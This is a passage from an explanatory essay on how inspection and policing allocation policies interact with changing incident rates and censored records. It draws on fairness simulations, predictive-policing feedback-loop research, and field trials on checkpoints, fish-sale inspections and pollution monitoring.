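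A planner who sees both current rates and always sends the inspector to the worse site visits A for the first six weeks. By week 7, A's rate has fallen to 0.941 and B's has risen to 0.955, so the inspector goes to B and alternates from then on. The total of 48.9 is the lowest any policy can achieve here. To see why, suppose the current rates are a at site A and b at site B, with a > b. Visiting A and then B misses b + 0.99a incidents, while visiting B and then A misses a + 0.99b. Both orders leave the sites in the same condition, but the first misses 0.01(a − b) fewer incidents. A planner who visited B first would find an even larger gap between the rates the next week and would then visit A, so swapping the two visits would have been better. Applying this argument backwards from the last week shows that the worse site should always come first.

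So the planner in this example needs only to keep up with the response, not predict it, but that is because the two sites happen to react in the same way. Suppose instead site C has 1.0 incidents a week regardless of visits, while site D has 0.9 and each visit there leads to a repair that permanently lowers its rate by 5%. A planner who goes to the site with the higher current rate will always choose C and miss 46.8 incidents in a year. A planner who spends the first 18 weeks at D and the rest at C would miss only about 30, because D's rate would have fallen to 0.36 by then. Current rates alone don't show that a visit to D has a lasting benefit and a visit to C has none. The planner also needs to know the rate at the site nobody visited, which ordinary inspection records do not contain.

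### From fixed rates to moving ones

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2019) studies how to divide a limited resource, such as police patrols, among districts when the planner sees only the incidents that the resource uncovers. Its fairness condition requires that someone who commits a crime be equally likely to be arrested whichever district they live in. The researchers tested their learning algorithm on Philadelphia crime records. In their problem, patrols affect how many crimes the police discover but not how many crimes people commit.

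Alexander D'Amour and colleagues added that effect in 2020. Their simulations run on ML-fairness-gym, a free software framework from Google. Srinivasan (2020), one of D'Amour's co-authors, describes the framework in *ML-fairness-gym* as a loop in which a decision-maker acts, the simulated environment changes in response, and the decision-maker sees part of the new state before acting again. Srinivasan presents it as a way to study systems too complicated to solve with algebra. Besides the allocation of attention, it includes simplified versions of bank lending, college admissions and vaccination.

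In the attention problem, a planner has N units of attention to divide among K sites at each step. The number of incidents at a site is random, with an average equal to the site's current rate, and each unit catches at most one incident. If a site has six incidents and four units, the planner misses two. The rate then changes as follows, where a is the number of units the site received and d sets the strength of the response:

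- if a = 0, the rate rises by d;
- if a is 1 or more, the rate falls by d × a.

In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) report that the policy they call purely greedy discovered the most incidents of all those D'Amour and colleagues compared, and also counted as the fairest. This policy estimates each site's incident rate and assigns the units one at a time, each to the site where an incident is most likely.

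This result is more encouraging for a simple rule than the two-site example might suggest. But the greedy policy, unlike a static optimum such as "always A", updates its estimates and shifts its attention as the rates change. The result also comes from one set of parameters, and Yu and colleagues went on to show how much it depends on them.

### How five more sites undid the greedy policy

Yu and colleagues compared the greedy policy with policies learned by trial and error in the simulation. They began with five sites, six units and d = 0.1. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the starting rates in this version as 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.5. These add up to an average of 22.5 incidents per step, of which the six units can catch at most six.

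With five sites, the greedy policy still worked, but it scored worse than the learned policies, and its average incident rate stayed well above theirs. It tended to assign all its units to one site at a time, lowering that site's rate while the other four rose, so the rates swung up and down. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of sites to ten without adding any units, the greedy policy could no longer control the average incident rate, which rose sharply.

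The rule for changing rates explains why. If k sites receive at least one unit, their rates fall by a total of N × d, while the other K − k sites each rise by d. The total therefore changes by

d × (K − k − N)

at each step, as long as no rate has reached zero. The table gives this change for six units and d = 0.1.

| Sites that receive attention | Change in the total rate with 5 sites | Change in the total rate with 10 sites |
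|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 | not possible | −0.2 |

With five sites, even the most lopsided allocation brings the total down, so concentrating the units only slows the improvement. With ten, the total rises under any allocation that covers fewer than four sites. Putting all six units on one site adds 0.3 incidents a step, or 30 after 100 steps. Sending one unit to each of the six worst sites would bring the total down by 0.2 a step, so the rise comes from concentrating the units, not from targeting bad sites. A test with five sites would not reveal this problem.

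According to Xu and colleagues, the original scoring awards one point for each incident discovered and deducts a quarter of a point for each one missed. A planner that catches six of 22 incidents in a step therefore scores 2 points, while a step with no incidents scores zero. Yu and colleagues report that one learned policy scored poorly with five sites because it pushed incident rates to zero early. The more successful policies kept rates in a range where they could keep finding incidents. An inspectorate that wants to prevent accidents would rank these policies in the opposite order.

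The fairness measure can also mislead. Yu and colleagues compute the share of incidents discovered at each site and take the gap between the highest and lowest shares. By this definition, a planner who discovers 5% of incidents at every site is perfectly fair. With ten sites, the greedy policy was fairer by this measure than two of the three main learned policies, even though its performance had collapsed.

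### Later versions of the same simulation

Xu and colleagues found the original five-site version too easy to reveal differences in fairness between methods. A learned policy that made no attempt to be fair had a gap of only about 0.05 between the best-served and worst-served sites, and every other method they tried did about the same. They therefore built a harder version with 30 units and starting rates between 12.5 and 30, in which sites react at different speeds and neglect does more damage than attention can quickly repair.

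At the site with the highest starting rate, a step without attention raises the rate by 0.08 and each unit lowers it by 0.004, so undoing one step of neglect takes 20 units. At the site with the lowest starting rate, neglect adds 2 incidents a step and each unit removes 0.04, so undoing it would take 50 units, more than the planner has. But a single unit is enough to prevent the rise, so a planner has a strong reason to keep at least one unit at every site. Xu and colleagues also changed the score to count only missed incidents, which removes the reward for keeping a supply of incidents to discover.

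Their own method, which penalises unequal discovery over the whole run, had the smallest gap between sites and the best score. Giving fairness more weight slightly improved the score in the harder version and did not change it in the original. The gap narrowed partly because incidents fell at the worst-served site but also, less reassuringly, because they rose at the best-served one. Xu and colleagues did not rerun the hand-written greedy policy (the policy they call greedy is learned), so their results neither confirm nor contradict its collapse.

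*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) let neglected sites deteriorate at different speeds. It distinguished short-term fairness, which meant giving every site the same amount of attention, from long-term fairness, which meant ending up with similar incident rates. Yu and colleagues' method divided attention most equally but was among the worst for long-term fairness and for the overall score. This makes sense if some sites need more attention than others to keep their incident rates from rising. Hu and colleagues' method did best on long-term fairness and kept high scores.

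In all three papers, each paper's own method finished at or near the top in the version that paper emphasised. Yu and colleagues' method did well with ten sites and badly in both later versions. This may be partly because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the versions also differ in ways that could change the ranking by themselves. Someone choosing a policy can learn more from the disagreement between the papers than from any one ranking.

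Changing incident rates also make fairness harder to measure over time. Srinivasan reports that in the lending simulation, a bank that treated creditworthy applicants from two groups equally at every step did not treat them equally over the whole run. The same can happen with inspections. Suppose inspectors discover half the incidents at both sites in the first year and 90% at both in the second. If site A had 100 incidents in the first year and 10 in the second, they discovered 59 out of 110, or 54%. If site B had 10 and then 100, they discovered 95 out of 110, or 86%. The inspections were fair in each year but not over the two years together, because most of A's incidents happened in the first year, when inspectors discovered a smaller share.

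In the lending simulation, the bank that aimed for equal treatment lent more to the disadvantaged group than a bank that only maximised profit, but it sometimes lent to people who could not repay. The additional defaults widened the gap in credit scores. Srinivasan points out that the policy helped the group if judged by access to loans, but harmed it if judged by credit scores.

### Did the modeller build in the result?

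A sceptic could object that these simulations prove very little, because their conclusion that neglecting sites is a bad idea follows from the assumption that neglected sites get worse. The same objection applies to the two-site example. A fair way to test the example is to change the assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

| Assumed weekly response | Missed by "always A" | Missed by alternating |
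|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 49.4 |
| Visited site falls 1%, other site rises 1% | 61.0 | 49.1 |
| Visited site falls 1%, other site stays the same | 46.8 | 43.5 |
| Visited site stays the same, other site rises 1% | 61.0 | 56.1 |
| Both sites fall 1%, whichever one gets the visit | 36.6 | 38.7 |

Alternating wins if visits improve a site or if neglect harms it. The original assumption included both effects, but either is enough. Alternating does not win in the last row, where managers at B hear about a visit to A and make repairs too. The response there is as strong as in the second row, but it is the same whichever site the inspector visits. To choose between the two policies, an inspectorate would need to know what happens at the factories it doesn't visit, as well as that factories respond to inspections by about 1% a week.

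The attention simulation has a similar weak point. Under its rule, the first unit at a site lowers the next rate by 2d, because it turns a rise of d into a fall of d. Each further unit lowers the rate by only d. This favours policies that spread attention thinly, but the simulation does not test whether a token visit would have that extra effect in reality.

*What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) uses a different rule in its version of the attention problem. A site's rate falls by a fixed amount if the planner deals with more than half of its incidents, and rises otherwise. Suppose two sites have six incidents each and the planner has six units. Under the original rule, sending three units to each site lowers both rates. Under the majority rule it raises both, since three out of six is not more than half, and the planner would do better to send four units to one site and two to the other.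 Both rules are plausible, since a brief visit might remind managers that the inspectorate exists, or it might teach them that inspectors overlook most of what is wrong. But the rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether to spread attention. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* also notes that the choice of parameters and starting conditions can lead to the groups faring alike or taking turns being ahead.

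Fairness results in other settings also depend on assumptions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a paper from the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In that paper, the same fairness constraint could narrow or widen a gap between groups, depending on whether being accepted mainly helped people advance or mainly weakened their motivation to improve.

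The objection is therefore right about any claim that alternating is better than "always A" in general, or that inspectors should always spread out, because those conclusions follow from the assumed response. It is much weaker against the claim that a ranking of policies based on fixed rates is fragile. One plausible response that reverses the ranking is enough to support that claim, and a change of 1% a week is small enough to go unnoticed for months. The simulation also produces results that few people would guess from reading the rule for the two sites, such as "always A" staying ahead for ten weeks, or four being a critical number with ten sites and six units. A planner can use results like these to decide what to measure and to look for the break-even response.

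A simulation of this kind can't show how large the response would be in a real city. In the original version of the attention problem, a single unit lowers the highest starting rate, 8, by 1.25% and the lowest, 1.5, by 6.7%. These figures don't come from a study of real sites, and a step could represent a day or a year. The rates at neglected sites also rise at the same pace forever, whereas conditions at a real factory can only worsen until its machines stop or its workers leave. The 2022 survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes even the social groups in ML-fairness-gym as synthetic.

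The framework's developers warned that the policies that do best in it won't necessarily work in the real world, according to VentureBeat's *Google's ML-fairness-gym lets researchers study the long-term effects of AI's decisions*. Five years later, Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) still described a lack of realistic environments, built on the limited real data available, as a significant obstacle to research on systems with several interacting decision-makers. Running the same simulation more times would not remove that obstacle, because each run repeats the assumed response. Only observations of real sites under different levels of inspection can show whether the assumed 1% a week is too high, too low or in the wrong direction.

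## When the policy changes only what gets recorded

An inspectorate's own records are a poor source of such observations, because they cover only the sites that inspectors visited. Records that exist only where a policy looked or acted are called *censored data*. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) deals with the same problem in Los Angeles, where case managers match homeless people to permanent housing, a short-term rent subsidy or services alone. The city's data record whether a person returned to homelessness after the help they received, but not what would have happened with a different kind of help.

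Censoring hides some of a model's mistakes but not others. Suppose a bank is too optimistic about bakers and too pessimistic about florists. It lends to bakers, more of them default than it predicted, and it corrects its model. It refuses florists, so it never finds out whether they would have repaid, and it keeps making the same mistake however often it retrains.

When the data are counts of incidents, censoring can also make a policy drift even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Extra visits produce extra records, which seem to justify still more visits. Most research on this problem concerns police patrols.

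### Drug arrests in Oakland

The American company PredPol sold software that forecast where crimes would happen. Its algorithm came from earthquake research and treats each recorded crime as temporarily raising the risk of another nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and register earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police officers are not everywhere to record crimes.

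In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug crime in Oakland, California, without using police data. They combined a national health survey that asks people about drug use with a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents who match the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

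Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This result involves no feedback, because the hypothetical patrols added no records. To introduce feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the targeted places relative to the rest of the city.

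The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any of PredPol's predictions, and the company has claimed that it does not forecast drug crime. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human-rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, says that they chose drug crime because health surveys provide a second measure of it. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and most drug use happens in homes and other indoor places. The FAQ also argues that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates being right. That is true, but the result does depend on the assumed 20%, which Lum and Isaac did not estimate from real patrols. The evidence that the records misrepresent drug use is therefore stronger than the evidence about how fast a feedback loop would make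 them worse.

### A patrol that follows its own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. One officer covers neighbourhoods A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for.
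2. The officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A in neighbourhood A or λ_B in neighbourhood B. These true rates never change.
3. Each discovery adds a ball of that neighbourhood's colour to the urn.

Ensign and colleagues want each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime. If the two rates are equal, each should get half. Instead, A's share settles at a random level x, with a probability density proportional to

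x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 900 red balls and 100 black ones, A's share almost certainly ends up between 87% and 93%. A short history lets chance invent a difference between the neighbourhoods, and a long one preserves whatever difference the old records contained.

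If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, each black ball the officer draws (for B) has an 11% chance of adding another, compared with 10% for each red ball (for A). B's records therefore compound faster and eventually far outnumber A's.

The loop can be very slow. If every draw and discovery followed its average, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need about 13,500 daily patrols, or 37 years, before B's share reached even 60%. The loop runs faster if the planner discards old records, because each new discovery then makes up a larger share of the remaining records. Police software often relies on recent data, so Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day in their simulations.

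The simulations used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The busiest area in the police records had 609 past incidents, the second busiest had 379, and a randomly chosen area had 7. The estimated numbers of drug-use incidents per day were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. Dividing patrols in proportion to these estimates would send 56.7% of them to the busiest area when it was paired with the second busiest, and 61.0% when it was paired with the random area. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, the urn converged to sending every patrol to the busiest area in both comparisons.

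Residents also report incidents, and they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight on reports and 1 − w the weight on discoveries. On an average day, A's new records then have a total weight of λ_A[w + (1 − w)x], since discoveries in A happen only on the share x of days when the officer is there. For B the total is λ_B[w + (1 − w)(1 − x)]. The urn settles where A's share of the new records equals x. Solving for x with the Oakland estimates gives these shares for the busiest area:

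| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols, against the second-busiest area | Share of patrols, against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 25% | 66% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 66% |
| 100% (correct share) | 57% | 61% |

Ensign and colleagues simulated the equal weighting and emphasised that the urn still settles on the wrong share. But an error of three to five percentage points is much less serious than sending every patrol to one area. The loop should therefore be weak for offences that residents usually report. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so it is close to the top row of the table.

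The table also assumes that residents of both areas report incidents equally readily. If people in the second-busiest area reported half as often, the busiest area would get 72% of patrols instead of 57%, even if the planner ignored discoveries. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of this problem by Akpinar and co-authors, based on Bogotá. In that simulation, forecasts based on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

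Semsar and colleagues ran a simulation of Baltimore in which the crimes came from police records and stayed the same wherever officers went. Any change in the forecasts therefore came from changes in which crimes were recorded. In an example with 40 officers, patrols were more concentrated after 300 days than on the first day. This happened with both PredPol's algorithm and simpler maps of past crime. In some versions, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

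### Discounting discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that counts a discovery for less if the officer was likely to be there anyway. After each discovery, the planner draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball is the other colour. This recovers the true rates for the following reasons:

1. If A has a share x of the balls, the chance of a discovery in A on a given day is xλ_A. In B it is (1 − x)λ_B.
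2. The planner keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − x and a discovery in B with probability x.
3. The chance of adding a ball is therefore x(1 − x)λ_A for A and x(1 − x)λ_B for B.
4. The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current division of patrols.
5. As new balls come to outnumber the original ones, A's share approaches λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), its true share of crime.

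For example, suppose both rates are 10% and the officer is in A on 900 days out of 1,000. The officer discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The planner keeps a tenth of the first group and nine-tenths of the second, leaving 9 of each. Dividing each count by the chance of a patrol in that area would also work without discarding records, since 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 are both 100. Analysts use the same reweighting in off-policy evaluation. If the log includes residents' reports, only the officer's discoveries need correcting, because the reports do not depend on where the officer went.

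With the correction, the simulated urns appeared to converge to the correct shares, 56.7% and 61.0%. Ensign and colleagues then applied the correction to PredPol's published algorithm by filtering its input records, leaving the algorithm itself unchanged. They ran each simulation 300 times, with each run covering a year. The unfiltered forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct shares, and adding many reports from residents did not seem to fix this. The filtered forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares, though they were still noisy.

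The correction works only if every site has some chance of a visit. It would work for the softer version of the inspectorate's ranking, in which factories with good records still have a 5% chance, but not for the strict top 400, because the other factories are never visited and there are no visit records to weight. Very small chances also make the results unreliable. If a factory has a 1% chance of a visit, each violation found there counts as 100, so one lucky or unlucky visit can change the ranking.

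The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding incidents in both neighbourhoods. If they search twice as many people per patrol in A, the corrected urn will still give A too many patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports do not follow the true crime rates.

### Two sites with partial records

In the urn model, only the records change. Censoring can also hide a real change in the world. In the two-site example, a visit lowers a site's rate by 1% and a week without one raises it by 1%. A planner who saw both current rates did not send the inspector to B until week 7. Suppose the planner now learns a site's rate only from the inspector's report at the end of a visit, and remembers B as having 0.9 incidents a week.

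The reports from A fall slowly, and at the end of week 11 A's rate is 0.895. B's rate has reached about 1.0, so the inspector goes there in week 12. The planner keeps using 0.895 for A while the actual rate rises unseen, and sends the inspector back in week 24. Over the year, this planner misses 49.1 incidents, compared with 48.9 for one who sees both rates. The missing records make little difference because the planner eventually sends the inspector to B as A improves.

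If visits do not lower A's rate, the inspector never switches to B, because every report from A records a rate of 1.0 and the planner's estimate for B stays at 0.9. B's rate climbs to about 1.5 by the end of the year, as it did under "always A". The records look stable throughout, so retraining on them would confirm the policy every week.

A single check on B would not be enough. If the inspector went there in week 13, she would find a rate of 1.01, and the planner would keep her at B from then on, while A got worse without anyone seeing it. The planner needs regular information about whichever site the inspector is not visiting.

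### Telling a recording effect from a response

The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that gets recorded, and a policy can change both. Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults a year and the police record 40% of them, or 400. If extra officers prevent 100 assaults but also raise the recorded share to 45%, the police will record 405, slightly more than before, even though assaults have fallen by a tenth.

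Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, found this pattern in 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. They compared police records with a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. The two sources gave similar estimates of the effect of extra police on property crime, but different estimates for violent crime. Vollaard and Hamed concluded that larger forces reduced violent crime but also recorded a larger share of it. Their earlier working paper, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), attributes the difference between the estimates to how police recorded violent incidents, not to changes in how often the public reported them.

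An inspectorate that steps up its visits to a district could compare the violations it records with data that does not depend on the policy, to separate changes in actual violations from changes in how many get recorded.

| Recorded violations | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Unchanged | Inspectors are recording more of the same violations |
| Up | Up | Conditions have got worse, and recording may have increased too |
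| Unchanged | Down | Conditions have improved, and inspectors are recording a larger share |
| Down | Unchanged | Managers are hiding violations, or inspectors are recording fewer |

The independent source can be incomplete, as long as its coverage doesn't change at the same time as the policy or because of it. For example, a survey that always misses half of all injuries still shows the correct percentage change.

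**Random visits** show conditions at sites that the policy would otherwise ignore. They measure the same thing as ordinary inspections, so the results are easy to compare, but there are usually few of them. If the inspectorate chooses 40 of its 400 visits at random and a tenth of factories have a serious violation, those 40 visits could easily find anywhere from 1 to 8 such factories. Inspectors may also search less thoroughly if they know that a factory was chosen at random, and no random visit will reveal a defect that managers know how to hide.

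Surveys can pick up incidents that nobody reported to the authorities, but they also miss some violence. *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime* (Francis and Walby, 2025) examines England and Wales, where the main crime survey shows violence falling while police records show it rising. In the year to March 2023, the police recorded 2.1 million violent crimes and the survey estimated 1.0 million. The trends differ partly because the police became better at recording crime. A 2014 review found that they properly recorded only 67% of violent offences, while a 2024 review of nine forces found that they accurately recorded 92.4% of all crimes. But the survey's response rate had fallen to 42%. The survey also leaves out people in prisons, care homes and domestic-violence shelters, and counts only some of the attacks on people who suffer many. Francis and Walby conclude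 that the true trend is uncertain.

**Hospital records** do not depend on where inspectors or police officers go, so they can reveal a great deal of violence that police records miss. In Khayelitsha, South Africa, *Matching study using health and police datasets for characterising interpersonal violence* matched only 104 of 708 patients with violent injuries to a police report, though some matches may have failed because of misspelled names. But hospitals see only people who are hurt badly enough to seek treatment, and coverage varies from one set of records to another. In Toronto, *Patterns of Urban Violent Injury* found 141 assaults a year per 100,000 adults in ambulance records and 329 in emergency-room records. Public hospital figures in Brazil exclude private hospitals, which took 39% of all admissions in 1998 and 30% in 2008, according to *Crime and violence in Brazil*. An analyst could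 mistake a shift like that for a rise in violence. Hospital records would count factory injuries but miss an unguarded machine that has not yet hurt anyone.

**Reports from the public** depend partly on policing. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of 26 American cities in which 10% more officers per head went with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites research from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A policy that improves trust in the police could raise the number of reports without any increase in crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies for Bolivia, therefore counts the crimes that happen separately from the crimes that people report.

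Where no independent source exists, analysts can compare places that ought to have similar records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose crime reporting differs from that of their closest matches. An unusual area may be worth a visit, but the difference is not an estimate of unrecorded crime. If the policy has distorted the records of all similar areas in the same way, the comparison will not detect it.

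## Field evidence from policing, inspection and pollution monitoring

Researchers have used undercover shoppers, satellites and police accident reports to test whether and how fish sellers, polluters and drivers respond to monitoring. The first two can measure behaviour without relying on the inspectors whose effect is being tested. Under *simple deterrence*, people offend less because they see a greater risk of punishment, and an agency does well to put its checks where offences are most common. But people may also *learn the policy*, working out where and when checks happen and offending in other places or at other times. An agency that always checks the worst place may then achieve very little.

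### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

The closest real test of "always A" was a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each police chief first ranked the three best spots for catching drunk drivers. At 75 stations, officers always set up at the best spot, on the best day of the week. At 72 others, they rotated among the three spots on random days. The remaining 76 were control stations and ran no campaign. The researchers also randomised the number of checkpoints, from one to three a week, and the length of the campaign, from about one month to three. Drivers had little experience of such checks, and surveyors saw only seven checkpoints in 925 nights at control stations.

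The fixed rule was the static optimum according to the chiefs' rankings, because it put every checkpoint where officers expected to find the most drunk drivers. The table shows the change in night-time accidents and deaths relative to the control stations, during the campaign and the following 90 days. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Checkpoints | Change in night accidents | Change in night deaths |
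|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the best spot | −8% (−31% to +15%) | −22% (−55% to +11%) |
| Rotating among three spots | −35% (−58% to −13%) | −36% (−75% to +4%) |

The difference between the two rules is statistically significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.49). The paper's abstract gives lower figures for rotating checkpoints, 17% for accidents and 25% for deaths, but the results section presents these as averages over both rules. The accident figures come from police reports, so a campaign could in principle have changed how officers recorded accidents. Daytime accidents did not change significantly, which makes such a change less likely.

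Both groups of stations had a similar number of checkpoints, so the amount of enforcement cannot explain the difference. The arrest pattern suggests that drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At fixed sites, the number of drunk drivers caught per checkpoint fell by about 0.10 with each week of the campaign (standard error 0.03), compared with an overall average of about 1.3. At rotating sites, it hardly changed. If the drivers who disappeared from the fixed sites had stopped driving drunk, accidents should have fallen there too. They did not fall significantly, which suggests that many of these drivers had taken another road, although the confidence interval does not rule out a moderate reduction in accidents.

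A last round of checks complicates this account. After the campaign, officers at all types of station, including controls, were asked to hold one checkpoint at the second-best spot. Officers at stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than officers at control stations, although this estimate is not significant on its own. Simple displacement would have led them to catch more, because they had never checked that road before. Officers at rotating stations caught 63% fewer than those at control stations. Only 60% of stations held the final check, so both figures come from small samples.

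Banerjee and colleagues explain the result with a model in which drivers start with beliefs about the risk on each road and update them when they meet a checkpoint or use the road without meeting one. In the fitted model, drivers already thought the second road was risky, so a checkpoint on the first road scared them off both. They thought the third road was less risky, tried it, met no police and kept using it. The model fits the main patterns in the trial, but nobody counted drunk drivers on the third road at the fixed stations, so the evidence that they went there is indirect.

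In the model, the best policy also depends on what drivers believe at the start. For a station that can hold 20 checkpoints in 120 days, and with the beliefs estimated for Rajasthan, the best campaign lasts 100 days and puts only 40% of the checkpoints on the first road. If drivers already have accurate beliefs about police strategy, the best campaign lasts 20 days and puts 90% there. A concentrated policy can therefore be right where people know that the police also check other roads from time to time. The remaining 10% matters because drivers would otherwise learn that those roads had no checkpoints. These results come from simulations, and the police have not tested the second campaign.

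In the trial, rotation changed the day of the week as well as the place, so the results do not show which made the difference. Officers held only about 63% of the scheduled checkpoints, though this share did not differ significantly between the two rules. Banerjee and his co-authors registered the trial in August 2017, six years after the fieldwork, which was too late to commit to an analysis before collecting the data.

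### Visits that sellers can predict

Every September, Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment with the national fish service that varied how predictable inspections were during the 2015 ban. Fish sellers move between street markets in a regular weekly pattern, and those who move together form a circuit. The researchers randomly assigned 106 circuits to three groups. Inspectors were to visit 39 circuits on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 am, and 44 on days that the researchers varied from week to week. The other 23 were to get no visits. Separately, the researchers assigned 34 of the inspected circuits to about two visits a week and 49 to one. Inspectors could confiscate illegal hake and fine the seller $200, about two weeks' earnings.

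An analyst who assumed that sellers would not react would choose the predictable schedule. Both schedules provide the same number of visits to the same sellers, and the predictable one is cheaper because inspectors do not have to be on call.

Trained shoppers measured illegal sales by posing as customers and trying to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls. Unpredictable inspections reduced the chance that a stall would sell hake in any form by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1 to 38). Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points (95% confidence interval: a fall of 22 to a rise of 10). If the two schedules were equally effective, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Both effects are relative to a control group, where sales also fell sharply during the month.

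The planned number of visits did not depend on the type of schedule, so the comparison isolates the effect of what sellers could anticipate. Daily records of inspections and purchases show that, in the second half of the month, the same seller was more likely to offer hake at markets and on weekdays where she had not met an inspector. This suggests that sellers learned the schedule, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the fish service, not the researchers, chose which markets to inspect within each circuit. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also did not specify their tests of learning in advance.

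Sellers learned to evade the inspections as well as predict them. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed they had bought it before the ban, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. After inspections began, shoppers found neither trick in control markets more than 10 km from an inspected market.

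Hiding would also have led an agency that relied on what its inspectors could see to overestimate the programme's effect. In circuits with inspections and no publicity campaign, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 18 points (standard error 8). Including hidden and frozen fish reduces the estimated fall to 13 points (standard error 9), which is no longer statistically significant. A campaign to discourage customers from buying hake also reduced total sales by 13 points (standard error 7), but did not lead sellers to hide or freeze the fish.

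More frequent visits seemed to work less well, reducing total sales by 7 points, compared with 16 for weekly visits. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that sellers who met inspectors more often discovered the loopholes sooner. The week-by-week figures fit that explanation, since the two groups had similar results at first and diverged later. But the overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and in the researchers' simulations the disadvantage of frequent visits disappears in the long run. The evidence for unpredictable visits is much stronger than the evidence for less frequent ones.

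According to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, infrequent and unpredictable visits were the most cost-effective strategy. The fish service later inspected the most important markets less predictably, and the government expanded its publicity campaigns.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

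Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure air quality only one day in six. This is a cheap and accurate way to estimate average pollution if the air is no different on the days in between. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested that assumption with satellite data, which also cover the days when the monitors are off. He found that air quality in monitored areas was significantly worse on those days.

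Zou attributes the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days to brief cuts on monitored days. The cuts were larger when pollution was high and the city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Coincidence is unlikely, because a six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends would even out. A general fear of penalties is not a good explanation either, because it would reduce pollution on every day of the cycle.

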